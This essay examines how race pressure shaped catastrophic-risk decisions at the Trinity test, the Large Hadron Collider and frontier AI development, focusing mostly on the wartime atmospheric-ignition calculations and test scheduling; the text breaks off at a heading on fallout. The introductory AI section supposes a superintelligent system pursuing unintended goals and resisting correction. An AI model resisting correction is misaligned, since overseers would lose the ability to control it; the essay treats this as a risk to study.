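# Race pressure and catastrophic risk decisions: the Trinity test, the Large Hadron Collider and frontier AI

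## The three decisions and how a race can affect them

Since the 1940s, scientists and engineers have several times had to decide whether to go ahead with something that they or their critics thought might cause a global catastrophe. The builders of the first atomic bomb faced such a decision before they tested it in July 1945. So did the physicists who started the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in September 2008. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face one each time they train or release a new model. A rival, real or supposed, makes these decisions harder to make well, because the rival may finish first while they spend time assessing the danger.

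### What there was to decide

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. At its peak it employed about a thousandth of the US population, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. General Leslie Groves commanded it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The decision was whether to set off the first bomb in a desert test that Oppenheimer named Trinity. The laboratory had settled on an intricate design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Most of its scientists would not trust this design in combat without a test, according to Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. But they had to rule out atmospheric ignition. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had noticed that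 the explosion would produce more intense heat than had ever occurred on Earth, perhaps enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse in a self-sustaining reaction that would spread around the planet. Fallout, the radioactive dust that settles around and downwind of a nuclear explosion, was a smaller but far more likely danger. A few physicists judged the ignition risk in secret, Groves set the date, and the bomb went off just before 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945.

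A particle collider smashes beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study the results. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and was designed to reach higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Critics feared that its collisions might create something dangerous, and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists four candidates: microscopic black holes that might swallow the Earth; strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind; bubbles of a different vacuum, which would expand and destroy everything in their path; and magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. Similar fears had arisen in 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory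 in the United States. For the LHC, physicists from CERN and two outside institutes wrote a safety review, and a panel of five scientists examined it. The Scientific Policy Committee, which advises CERN's governing Council, then endorsed it unanimously. The Council heard the result on 20 June 2008, as CERN Courier reported in *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008), and the first protons went round the ring on 10 September.

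Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them by training software on very large amounts of data with very large amounts of computing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes artificial general intelligence, which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, from superintelligence, which would be far beyond them. The step from the first to the second might be short if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). The fear is that a superintelligent system might then pursue goals that nobody meant to give it and resist every attempt to correct it. Some people use "doom" from AI to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of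 civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Unlike the other two decisions, the AI decision has no single date. A company makes it again with each model, when it chooses to train further, use the model internally or release it, and companies largely make these choices themselves. There is also no agreed way to work out the risk. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a set of historical case studies from late 2023, points out that the bomb and collider physicists could rely on well-understood theory, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence or any experience of minds more capable than all humans.

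### Race pressure and its two effects

Race pressure is the push to act sooner because a rival may act first. It depends on what decision-makers believe about the rival. If they don't know that a rival is years behind or has given up, that rival can create as much pressure as one who is about to win.

A race can make the assessment of danger less careful. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when a competitor announces a breakthrough, developers often rush out a release and cut short their planned safety evaluations. Even if every planned test goes ahead, the people doing the checking may ask fewer questions, accept the first reassuring answer, or leave out the colleague most likely to object.

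Race pressure can also lead decision-makers to accept a danger they would have refused without competitors, even when they have assessed it well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists less evaluation and acceptance of greater uncertainty as separate effects that competitors may have on each other.

Suppose the assessment gives a probability *p* of catastrophe, and the deciders go ahead if *p* is below some limit *L*. A less careful assessment makes *p* unreliable, and probably too low if the assessors want the project to continue. Accepting more risk raises *L* but doesn't change *p*. More time and outside reviewers can correct an unreliable *p*, but they don't lower an *L* that is too high.

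Raising *L* in a race can be reasonable. With a danger like atmospheric ignition, the physics is the same whoever sets off the bomb. If a rival will run the same test anyway with probability *q*, holding back still leaves a risk of *p* × *q*, so going ahead adds only *p* × (1 − *q*). The added risk is half of *p* at *q* = 0.5 and all of *p* at *q* = 0. Ord notes that in 1942, if Teller was right, a secret German programme could have ignited the atmosphere just as the American one could.

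The problem is that the decision now depends on *q*, a belief about a rival's secret plans. This reasoning also leaves out the option of warning the rival. When two rivals both reason this way, each one's *q* is high largely because of the other's reasoning, so both may go ahead with something that neither would have done alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this collective-action problem, in which choices that are rational for each competitor need not produce the safest result for all of them. However, legal liability, agreements between competitors and customers' preference for reliable products can counteract this pressure.

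### Why assessment and go-ahead can come apart

Regulators have long separated risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a hazard, from risk management, the policy choice of what to do about it. A US committee drew this distinction in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The committee also wanted agencies to publish written assessments before deciding what to do, and to have outside scientists review them, according to the Council's later volume *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993).

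The collider reviews show how easily a risk assessment can leave out the policy question of how much risk is acceptable. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined the feared mechanisms at Brookhaven in detail and concluded that established physics firmly excludes them. They declined to say what probability of disaster would be acceptable, yet saw "no reason to delay" the machine. That is defensible if the physics leaves no room for doubt, since the risk would then meet any sane limit, but much less so if the case rests on a numerical probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined such a case. Another group of physicists had put the risk from ten years of RHIC at less than 2 in 100 million and called the bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied this figure, which was an upper bound and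 not an estimate, by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that under established policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Whether the physicists' bound justified running the collider therefore depended on which limit was right, and in Kent's view nobody had ever seriously examined that question.

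People can study a risk carefully and still make a reckless decision. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects market pressure to push AI companies to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable. This is one person's forecast, but better testing would not prevent the failure it describes.

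People can also decide against going ahead on the basis of a thin risk assessment. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His colleagues talked him out of it, and in 1974 a committee under Berg asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments of this type. They did, although they had almost no risk assessment to go on. According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that it was sensible to be cautious without data.

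Some experimental evidence also suggests that a race can lead people to accept more danger even when it cannot affect how well they assess it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played a game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The rules fixed the danger, so the race could not make players investigate it less carefully. The experimenters had predicted more caution under higher ceilings, but players facing 60 and 90 percent behaved alike. Players chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often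 than those who were ahead.

This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The setback also fell on the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe falls on everybody, and it is not obvious whether that difference would lead people to take more risk or less.

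### Six questions for each case

Telling the two effects apart in a real decision requires knowing more than whether it turned out well, and the answers to six questions provide most of the information needed.

1. Was there a rival? Somebody else had to be able to take the same step, or to win the same prize by another route. Existence says little about closeness: all five major powers in the Second World War had a bomb project of some kind, but Japan's had about 100 researchers and the Soviet Union's, in 1943, about 20 scientists.
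2. What did the deciders believe about the rival? The beliefs that count are those they held on the day of the go-ahead, not what historians or intelligence officers found out later.
3. How much time did the assessment get? The clock starts when somebody first raises the danger and stops at the go-ahead. A long interval may still contain only a few weeks of work.
4. Who made the assessment? Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord suggests a "red team" as well, a group with the job of finding the strongest arguments against proceeding.
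5. What result would have stopped the project? If no finding could have done so, the assessment had no part in the decision, however good it was. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, reportedly put his own limit at about three chances in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark now wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, as PC Gamer reported in *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. But a probability is only the *p* in the comparison, and somebody still has to name the *L*.
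6. What would delay have cost, and whom? Losing prestige, revenue or a bargaining advantage is a cost to the decider. Letting a worse actor get a dangerous technology first is a cost to everyone. The first is easy to mistake for the second, particularly for those who would bear it.

### The usual contrast

People who compare these cases tend to treat the bomb as a wartime race against Nazi Germany, the collider as no race, and AI as a commercial race. Ord made a similar distinction in 2022 between the bomb and newer technologies such as AI. He argued that the world was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies were not weapons, and that companies might well take the place of competing national programmes, so he hoped the arms-race dynamic would not return. Two years later a commission of the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general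 intelligence, and Rendall and colleagues describe a now well-established narrative in the United States of a race with China.

Every part of this contrast needs qualification. Germany had surrendered more than two months before the Trinity test. The LHC competed with the Tevatron collider near Chicago to find the Higgs boson, then the last undiscovered particle predicted by the standard theory of particle physics. In 2026, AI companies that had cited their rivals as a reason to proceed began to call for a slower pace.

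## 1942 to 1943: atmospheric ignition is examined under fear of a German bomb

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a handful of theoretical physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to HistoryNet, they met in two attic rooms of a campus building from the second week of the month. They had reason to hurry because Germany might be ahead. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that gives an atomic bomb its power, and four months later German officials had held a secret conference on its uses. Nobody at Berkeley knew how far the Germans had got since then.

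Fission took up little of the meeting. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) recalled that the others regarded his work on the fission bomb as settled and wanted to talk about something more interesting, so they turned to fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Teller hoped that the heat of a fission bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release far more energy. The physicist Enrico Fermi had suggested the idea the year before, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023). Teller arrived each morning with a new scheme, and overnight Hans Bethe, who had worked out which nuclear reactions power the stars, would find what was wrong with it.

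### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

Teller suggested that if a bomb could ignite a tank of deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air. In a 1991 interview, the transcript of which Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Oppenheimer called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton directed the Chicago laboratory then responsible for bomb design.

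Compton was on holiday with his family by a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells his account, in which Oppenheimer telephoned, took a long train journey and explained the danger by the lake, where nobody could overhear them. The article dates the trip to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer left from Los Alamos. The date must be a year too late, because Bethe and Serber both place the episode at Berkeley in the summer of 1942.

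While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe examined whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he came back. Serber recalled that the question lasted only a few hours. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave the time as one hour, but he was retelling the story some eighty years later. Bethe said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger from the first minute, and that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to go to Michigan.

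Seidel (1992), in *The Berkeley summer study*, judged that the worry about atmospheric ignition did not entirely disappear until the Trinity test, even though Bethe had shown on paper that ignition could not happen. Serber complained that Compton could not keep quiet about the idea and that it got into a document that went to Washington. Every so often somebody there noticed it and asked about it again.

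### Why the air does not burn

Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, another member of the Berkeley group, who worked it out in much more detail at Los Alamos. The fullest publicly available account is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Its reasoning resembles that for an ordinary fire, which spreads only if each burning patch produces more heat than it loses.

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei will normally fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires temperatures of billions of degrees. When they fuse, they can form magnesium and a fast helium nucleus and release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy, whereas a chemical reaction such as burning releases only a few electron volts per molecule. The fast fragments then hit other nuclei and heat them.

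Now the heat lost. Air this hot also contains loose electrons, seven for each nitrogen nucleus, and they soak up part of the energy. Each time an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation. Because air is transparent to this radiation, most of it flies straight out and does nothing to heat the surrounding air. The outcome therefore depends on one ratio:

*S* = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

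If *S* is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies. If it is below 1, the reaction can grow.

In the 1940s nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched and that each fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. In the more pessimistic of their two calculations, they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart. Later measurements suggest that the true rate is at most about half what they assumed.

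An ordinary best guess about nitrogen would have been much less safe than the worst-case assumption, because experts could evidently badly underestimate the rate of a reaction that no one had measured. In 1943, physicists at Purdue University measured how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. According to Chadwick and colleagues, the rate was so high that Bethe for a time refused to believe it, and measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed that this reaction was a hundred times more likely than fusion between two deuterium nuclei.

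Even under these assumptions, *S* stayed above 1 at every temperature. But it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Konopinski and his colleagues called this the one disquieting feature of their result.

The safety margin of 1.6 applies only at a temperature of 10 MeV, which no bomb could produce in enough air. The fast helium nuclei travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a fireball with a smaller radius would leak its energy away. Heating a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take all the energy from the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The three physicists estimated that at most 1 percent of the energy released would go into the air. Serber's lectures at Los Alamos equated one kilogram of fissioned uranium with about 20,000 tons of TNT. By that conversion, the Trinity explosion,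 at 18,600 tons, used up a little less than a kilogram of plutonium. Allowing for the 1 percent limit, it fell short of the dangerous condition by a factor of about a hundred million.

A bomb large enough to close this gap would create such a big fireball that escaping radiation would strike more electrons and carry off still more of their energy. The abstract of LA-602, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that this effect makes a chain reaction in air impossible.

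Konopinski and his colleagues were less confident on the report's last page, where they wrote that they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They added that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory, reassessed the danger in the 1970s. Its director reported that neither the atmosphere nor the sea could sustain such a reaction, even with unrealistically powerful bombs.

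### What had been calculated before Trinity

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Some writers have concluded that nobody calculated the risk of ignition until then. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) circulated one such account by its then director, Jason Matheny. He wrote that physicists did not calculate why ignition was impossible until after the test, and he urged today's scientists to assess their risks beforehand.

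The evidence is against his order of events. Bethe and Serber independently described a calculation in the summer of 1942. Carr writes in his history of Trinity that Konopinski demonstrated before the test that ignition could not happen, and Bethe also said that the matter was absolutely clear by then. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report on the subject in 1943, which historians know mainly from references to it.

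Most of this evidence is recollection by people who had an interest in appearing to have been careful. A letter from Teller to Fermi is better evidence because it dates from 31 October 1945, nine months before LA-602. Teller assured Fermi that careful calculations had ruled out a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because the conclusions at that time rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. So scientists had reached conclusions about the risk before the test. Teller did have a motive for the comparison, since he was arguing for the hydrogen bomb and it made the new weapon look safer.

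The physics was also available. According to Serber, Bethe had already shown at Berkeley that Teller's first design for a hydrogen bomb would fail because of the same extra energy loss that makes atmospheric ignition impossible even for giant bombs.

It is harder to establish how many of the numbers in LA-602 existed by July 1945. David Hawkins, the official historian of the wartime laboratory, wrote that physicists had given ignition the most careful attention early in the project. He described a calculation in which nitrogen fusion fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV, a temperature about a hundred times higher than the one at which they expected deuterium to start burning. But Nautilus dates his history to 1947, so he may have taken the figure from work done after July 1945.

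Most likely, Bethe did a quick check in July 1942, Konopinski did a longer one at Los Alamos from 1943, and a formal write-up followed in 1946. New worries may have prompted the write-up. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that a planned underwater test might set off fusion in the sea. Matheny's complaint holds in a weaker form. The physicists assessed the danger before the Trinity test, but the earliest detailed argument that outsiders can now examine dates from after it.

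### Compton's limit

Compton's reaction became public through his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and then through the novelist Pearl Buck, whose 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, described a conversation with him. Compton told her that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reported that he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than a roughly three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would vaporise the Earth. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project went on.

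The remark about slavery is fairly well sourced, since Ord quotes almost the same words as Compton's own recollection. But Compton was looking back from 1956, when he knew that his side had won the war and that the bomb had not ignited the air. He never had to accept Nazi rule to keep his word.

The evidence for the number is much weaker. It appears to come from Buck alone, and Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The figure has also changed in later accounts, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. AI Impacts notes that Compton lived for three more years and is not known to have disputed the article, and concludes that he probably did set this limit. But the lack of a known objection to a Sunday supplement article is weak evidence that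 he did.

In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's figure of three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied in the same journal the next year that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent found nothing in LA-602 that resembles an estimate of the risk or that could be used to derive one, and he could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure.

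Bethe had put it less strongly soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". His denial also does not settle what Compton thought. Bethe said the fear stayed in Compton's mind because Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one.

Air either can sustain the reaction or it can't, but probability still matters because physicists can be wrong about which. Ord gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT, and it was three times as large. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, when in fact it contributed more than the other. They had spent longer on that calculation than anyone had spent on ignition, and knew more about fusion by then. Ord therefore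 doubts that the wartime physicists could have put the chance of a major error below 1 percent.

The comparison is a fair warning about overlooked reactions, but an error of the same size would not have made Trinity dangerous. A factor of three exceeds the margin of 1.6, but that margin applies only at a temperature that the available energy was too small to reach by a factor of a hundred million. The air could have burned only if the physicists had missed an entirely different way for it to burn, and no calculation of the time could have shown that the chance of this was three in a million.

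Compton may well have had a limit in mind, and it may even have been three in a million. If so, that was the level of risk he would tolerate. The claim that the physicists measured the danger and found it just low enough is almost certainly false. The limit was also not especially strict. AI Impacts calculates that, with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have lived later.

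### The same fear in Germany

German leaders discussed a similar danger in 1942. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could control a nuclear reaction with absolute certainty or whether it might continue indefinitely. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was plainly displeased by the idea that the Earth might turn into a glowing star, although he also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. This worry was about runaway fission, whereas Teller's was about fusion in the air. Speer mentions no calculation like Bethe's, and his account is again a memoir from decades later.

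In 1942 Germany decided against the industrial programme that a bomb required, though research continued on a modest scale. The main reasons seem to have been practical, rather than fear of the ignition risk that the Americans took. Speer wrote that his talks with the physicists confirmed Hitler's existing view that there was little to gain from the subject. According to Nautilus, German scientists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money and effort went into the V-2 rocket. Inside Science also attributes the retreat mainly to logistics.

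Germany was largely abandoning its effort to build a bomb in the same year that the Berkeley group met. The Americans had no way of knowing this, and the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate, did not establish it until late 1944. In the meantime, they kept planning as if Germany were still competing to build a bomb.

### How the race affected the check

According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer decided that the German threat left them no choice but to continue working on the bomb while they investigated the danger. Calculations and uranium plants could not ignite the atmosphere, and the project was three years away from having a bomb that might, so they could keep working and still refuse to detonate it.

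However, stopping the project became harder each year. By 1945 the United States had spent about two billion dollars on it, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have needed a much stronger case than in 1942. If Bethe had taken longer to answer the ignition question, the decision to continue in the meantime would have mattered a great deal.

The check took very little of the project's time and labor. Bethe spent somewhere between an hour and a day on it, and Oppenheimer made one train journey. Konopinski's later work took longer, though nobody seems to have recorded how many weeks. He had only one or two collaborators, and a project with tens of thousands of workers could easily spare their time. The project therefore did not have to choose between speed and safety on this point, so the episode is poor evidence that it would have accepted a long delay to get an answer.

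Wartime secrecy limited who could take part. Ord notes that the calculations therefore had less outside review than a typical academic paper, and that the people making them wanted their country to have the bomb. There was at least argument within the group, since Bethe spent that summer attacking whatever Teller proposed. But Bethe doubted that fusion was easy to start, so he was inclined from the beginning to think the air was safe, which was also the conclusion that suited the project. Once Teller had given up his alarm, nobody had the job of defending it. Ord thinks the project should have had a second group working separately, which would have cost little more than the first.

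Fear of Germany had a clearer influence on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe thought it was a terrible weapon, but Nautilus reports that he worked on it because he assumed German scientists would have had the same idea. His mistaken belief about a rival led him to do something he would rather have refused.

It is a matter of judgement whether Compton would have kept to his condition if the answer had been unclear. He and Oppenheimer did take the danger seriously in the summer of 1942, when a German bomb seemed a real possibility, which is some evidence that he would have. Oppenheimer could have kept quiet, as Bethe would have done, but he crossed half the country to tell Compton, who had the authority to object.

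However, the condition seems to have existed only in Compton's mind. He did not see the calculations that were supposed to satisfy it, and by 1945 General Groves had more say than he did over whether a test took place. If the result had been unclear, people could also have argued that restraint was pointless if the Germans would run the same risk anyway, and nobody at Berkeley could have refuted that in 1942. To refuse firmly, the project would have needed a written limit, someone with the power to enforce it and a way to find out what the Germans were doing, and it had none of these in the summer of 1942.

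## 1944 to 1945: the German threat ends and the test goes ahead

In November 1944 French troops liberated Strasbourg, on the German border, and the Alsos mission followed them in. Documents from Rennes and Eindhoven had pointed to the city as a centre of atomic research, according to Big Think. The mission's chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist. He later learned that his superiors had picked him partly because he was expendable. He didn't work on the American bomb, so he had no secrets to give away if the Germans caught him.

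Alsos captured several German physicists who had disguised themselves as medics. They would not talk, but they had left papers behind, including correspondence with Heisenberg. Goudsmit and a colleague read these by candlelight while German guns shelled the city from across the Rhine. According to a recollection quoted by HistoryNet, both men yelled at the same moment. The papers showed that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. They had started work on a reactor but had never achieved a chain reaction, and their progress was about where the Americans' had been in 1940.

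### Who knew, and when

Groves, who controlled Alsos, did not consider the matter settled. Papers from one university could not rule out a secret plant elsewhere, and some 1,200 tons of uranium ore that the German army had taken from Belgium in 1940 were still missing. Alsos found most of the ore near Stassfurt in April 1945. Groves then wrote to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the capture seemed to "remove definitely any possibility" of a German bomb in this war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Germany surrendered a few weeks later.

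Somebody on the Allied side may have known much earlier. In a 1986 book, Arnold Kramish wrote that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for the British secret service, had reported the German decision to give up on a bomb. But Kramish documented this only thinly, according to the abstract of a physics conference talk, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, and other sources hardly mention Rosbaud. Even if the story is true, there is no sign that his report reached the people building the bomb.

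By the time the Strasbourg papers had settled most of the doubt about Germany, Alsos was acquiring a second purpose. When the mission entered Germany in February 1945, it had orders to keep German scientists and nuclear materials out of the hands of the Soviet Union, which was still an ally. One important plant, at Oranienburg north of Berlin, lay inside the planned Soviet zone, where American troops could not reach it first. Groves asked Marshall to have it destroyed, and 612 bombers dropped close to 2,000 tons of explosives on the plant on 15 March.

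### Why almost everybody stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, is generally described as the only scientist who left because of the news about Germany. He explained his decision in an essay forty years later. He had joined because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans had apparently abandoned their project. Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure prompted little debate at Los Alamos.

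Rotblat also wrote down what he remembered of other scientists' reasons for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would discuss how to use the bomb only after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with Rotblat but feared that leaving would harm their careers. This is one man's memory of colleagues he had disagreed with, though he was not especially harsh about them.

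Groves had never seen Germany as the project's only purpose. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Rotblat recalled him saying something similar over dinner in March 1944. The project's cost also gave officials a reason to want a working bomb before the war ended, whoever the enemy was. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that failure after such heavy spending would bring a merciless investigation.

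Oppenheimer gave his own explanation in April 1954, at the hearing on his security clearance (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). His lawyer asked whether the pace of work had changed when the war against Germany ended. Oppenheimer answered that it had increased, because people at the laboratory were "still more frantic to have the job done" and wanted the bomb ready before the war was over. He didn't think they had ever worked harder at speeding up than between the German surrender and the use of the bomb.

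Groves told the same hearing that, as far as he was concerned, the work had not accelerated, because the pressure had been at its maximum all along. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told him to save every day he could. Anyone on the project who expected a delay of even one day had to telephone Groves directly. The two men disagreed about whether the work sped up, but neither remembered it slowing down once Germany was no longer a threat.

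The end of the German threat removed race pressure in the strict sense. Japan had no serious prospect of a bomb, and the Soviet Union was years from one. The war might now end before the bomb was ready. Delay still mattered, because people were dying in the Pacific every day and the bomb might shorten the fighting. But this reason for hurrying had nothing to do with the argument that had persuaded many of the scientists to join. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who thinks people wrongly see a change of heart in scientists such as Leo Szilard, who later opposed using the bomb. In his view, the project's aim had gradually moved from deterring Germany to striking first.

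### A date set by a conference

Planning for a test had begun in March 1944, and construction in the New Mexico desert started that December, the month Rotblat left. The organisers first aimed for 4 July 1945, but on 14 June Oppenheimer changed the date to between 13 and 23 July. According to Maag and Rohrer's *Project Trinity, 1945-1946*, a history written for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, on 30 June the organisers set 16 July as the earliest date, although forecasters expected better weather on the 18th and 19th.

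Groves confirmed in 1970 that he had ordered the test for the 16th because of the Potsdam conference. President Truman was about to meet Stalin there, outside Berlin, to discuss the future of Europe and the war with Japan, and his officials wanted him to know whether he had an atomic bomb before he began to negotiate. Carr writes that by then a postponement was out of the question, whatever happened.

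If the test had been delayed by two or three days, to 19 July at the latest, Truman would still have had the result before he mentioned the weapon to Stalin, though he would have gone into the first sessions of the Potsdam conference without it. A coded telegram reached Stimson at Potsdam within hours of the explosion. About a week into the conference, Truman told Stalin informally that the weapon had "unusual destructive force". Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the project, showed little interest.

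In fairness to Groves, nobody knew in advance that one attempt would be enough. Two days before the test, a trial at Los Alamos with an identical device that lacked plutonium seemed to show that the real one would fail, until Bethe rechecked the data. If the bomb had needed repair, two days of slack at the start of the conference might have been useful. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't make the deadline more important. Missing the deadline would have weakened Truman's bargaining position, while testing in bad weather to meet it could harm ranchers who had no idea that there was a test.

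Groves applied the same rule to the bombs meant for Japan. Oppenheimer testified that he had proposed design changes to use the scarce nuclear material more efficiently. The two men may have disagreed about how long the changes would take, but Groves would not accept any delay.

### The weather on the last night

The organisers had chosen 4 a.m. for the test so that most people in the region would be asleep and few would see the flash. On the evening of 15 July a storm moved in. Donald Hornig, a young chemist who sat alone with the bomb at the top of its 30-metre steel tower, worried about lightning, but the tower was grounded, so a strike had almost no chance of setting off the bomb. The greater danger was that rain could wash radioactive dust out of the bomb's cloud and drop it in concentrated form on people living below.

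Groves wrote in his memoirs that some of Oppenheimer's advisers wanted to wait at least a day, and that he took Oppenheimer aside to talk privately. They had three options. They could fire on time and contaminate much of the surrounding country. They could wait a day or more for better weather and leave Truman without an answer. Or they could wait a few hours for the storm to pass, but more people would be awake and the secret would be harder to keep.

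They waited a few hours. Around 4:45 a.m. Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, predicted that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal". The senior leaders accepted this, and the countdown began at about 5:10. Carr sees the choice as a sacrifice of security for the sake of safety and international politics. The choice shows fairly clearly how the leaders ranked the three, since they would give up some secrecy to avoid firing in the rain but would not postpone the test to another day. Oppenheimer thought the weather bad enough to cancel a flight by two B-29 bombers over the test area, and sent them around the edge of the bombing range instead.

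Groves was still angry with Hubbard 25 years later and complained that he had not made a sound prediction. That seems unfair, because the organisers had known since June that the forecast favoured the 18th or 19th, and Hubbard did not pick the 16th.

During the wait, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first, then decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The story is weak evidence that the physicists were gambling with the planet, though writers sometimes use it that way. Bethe and Konopinski had long since concluded that atmospheric ignition could not happen, and nobody could have collected on a bet that the world would end. The serious betting at Los Alamos was about whether the bomb would fail. Norman Ramsey, a physicist, reportedly bet on an explosive yield of zero, and George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, bet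 Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that the explosive charge would work.

### The warning about fallout

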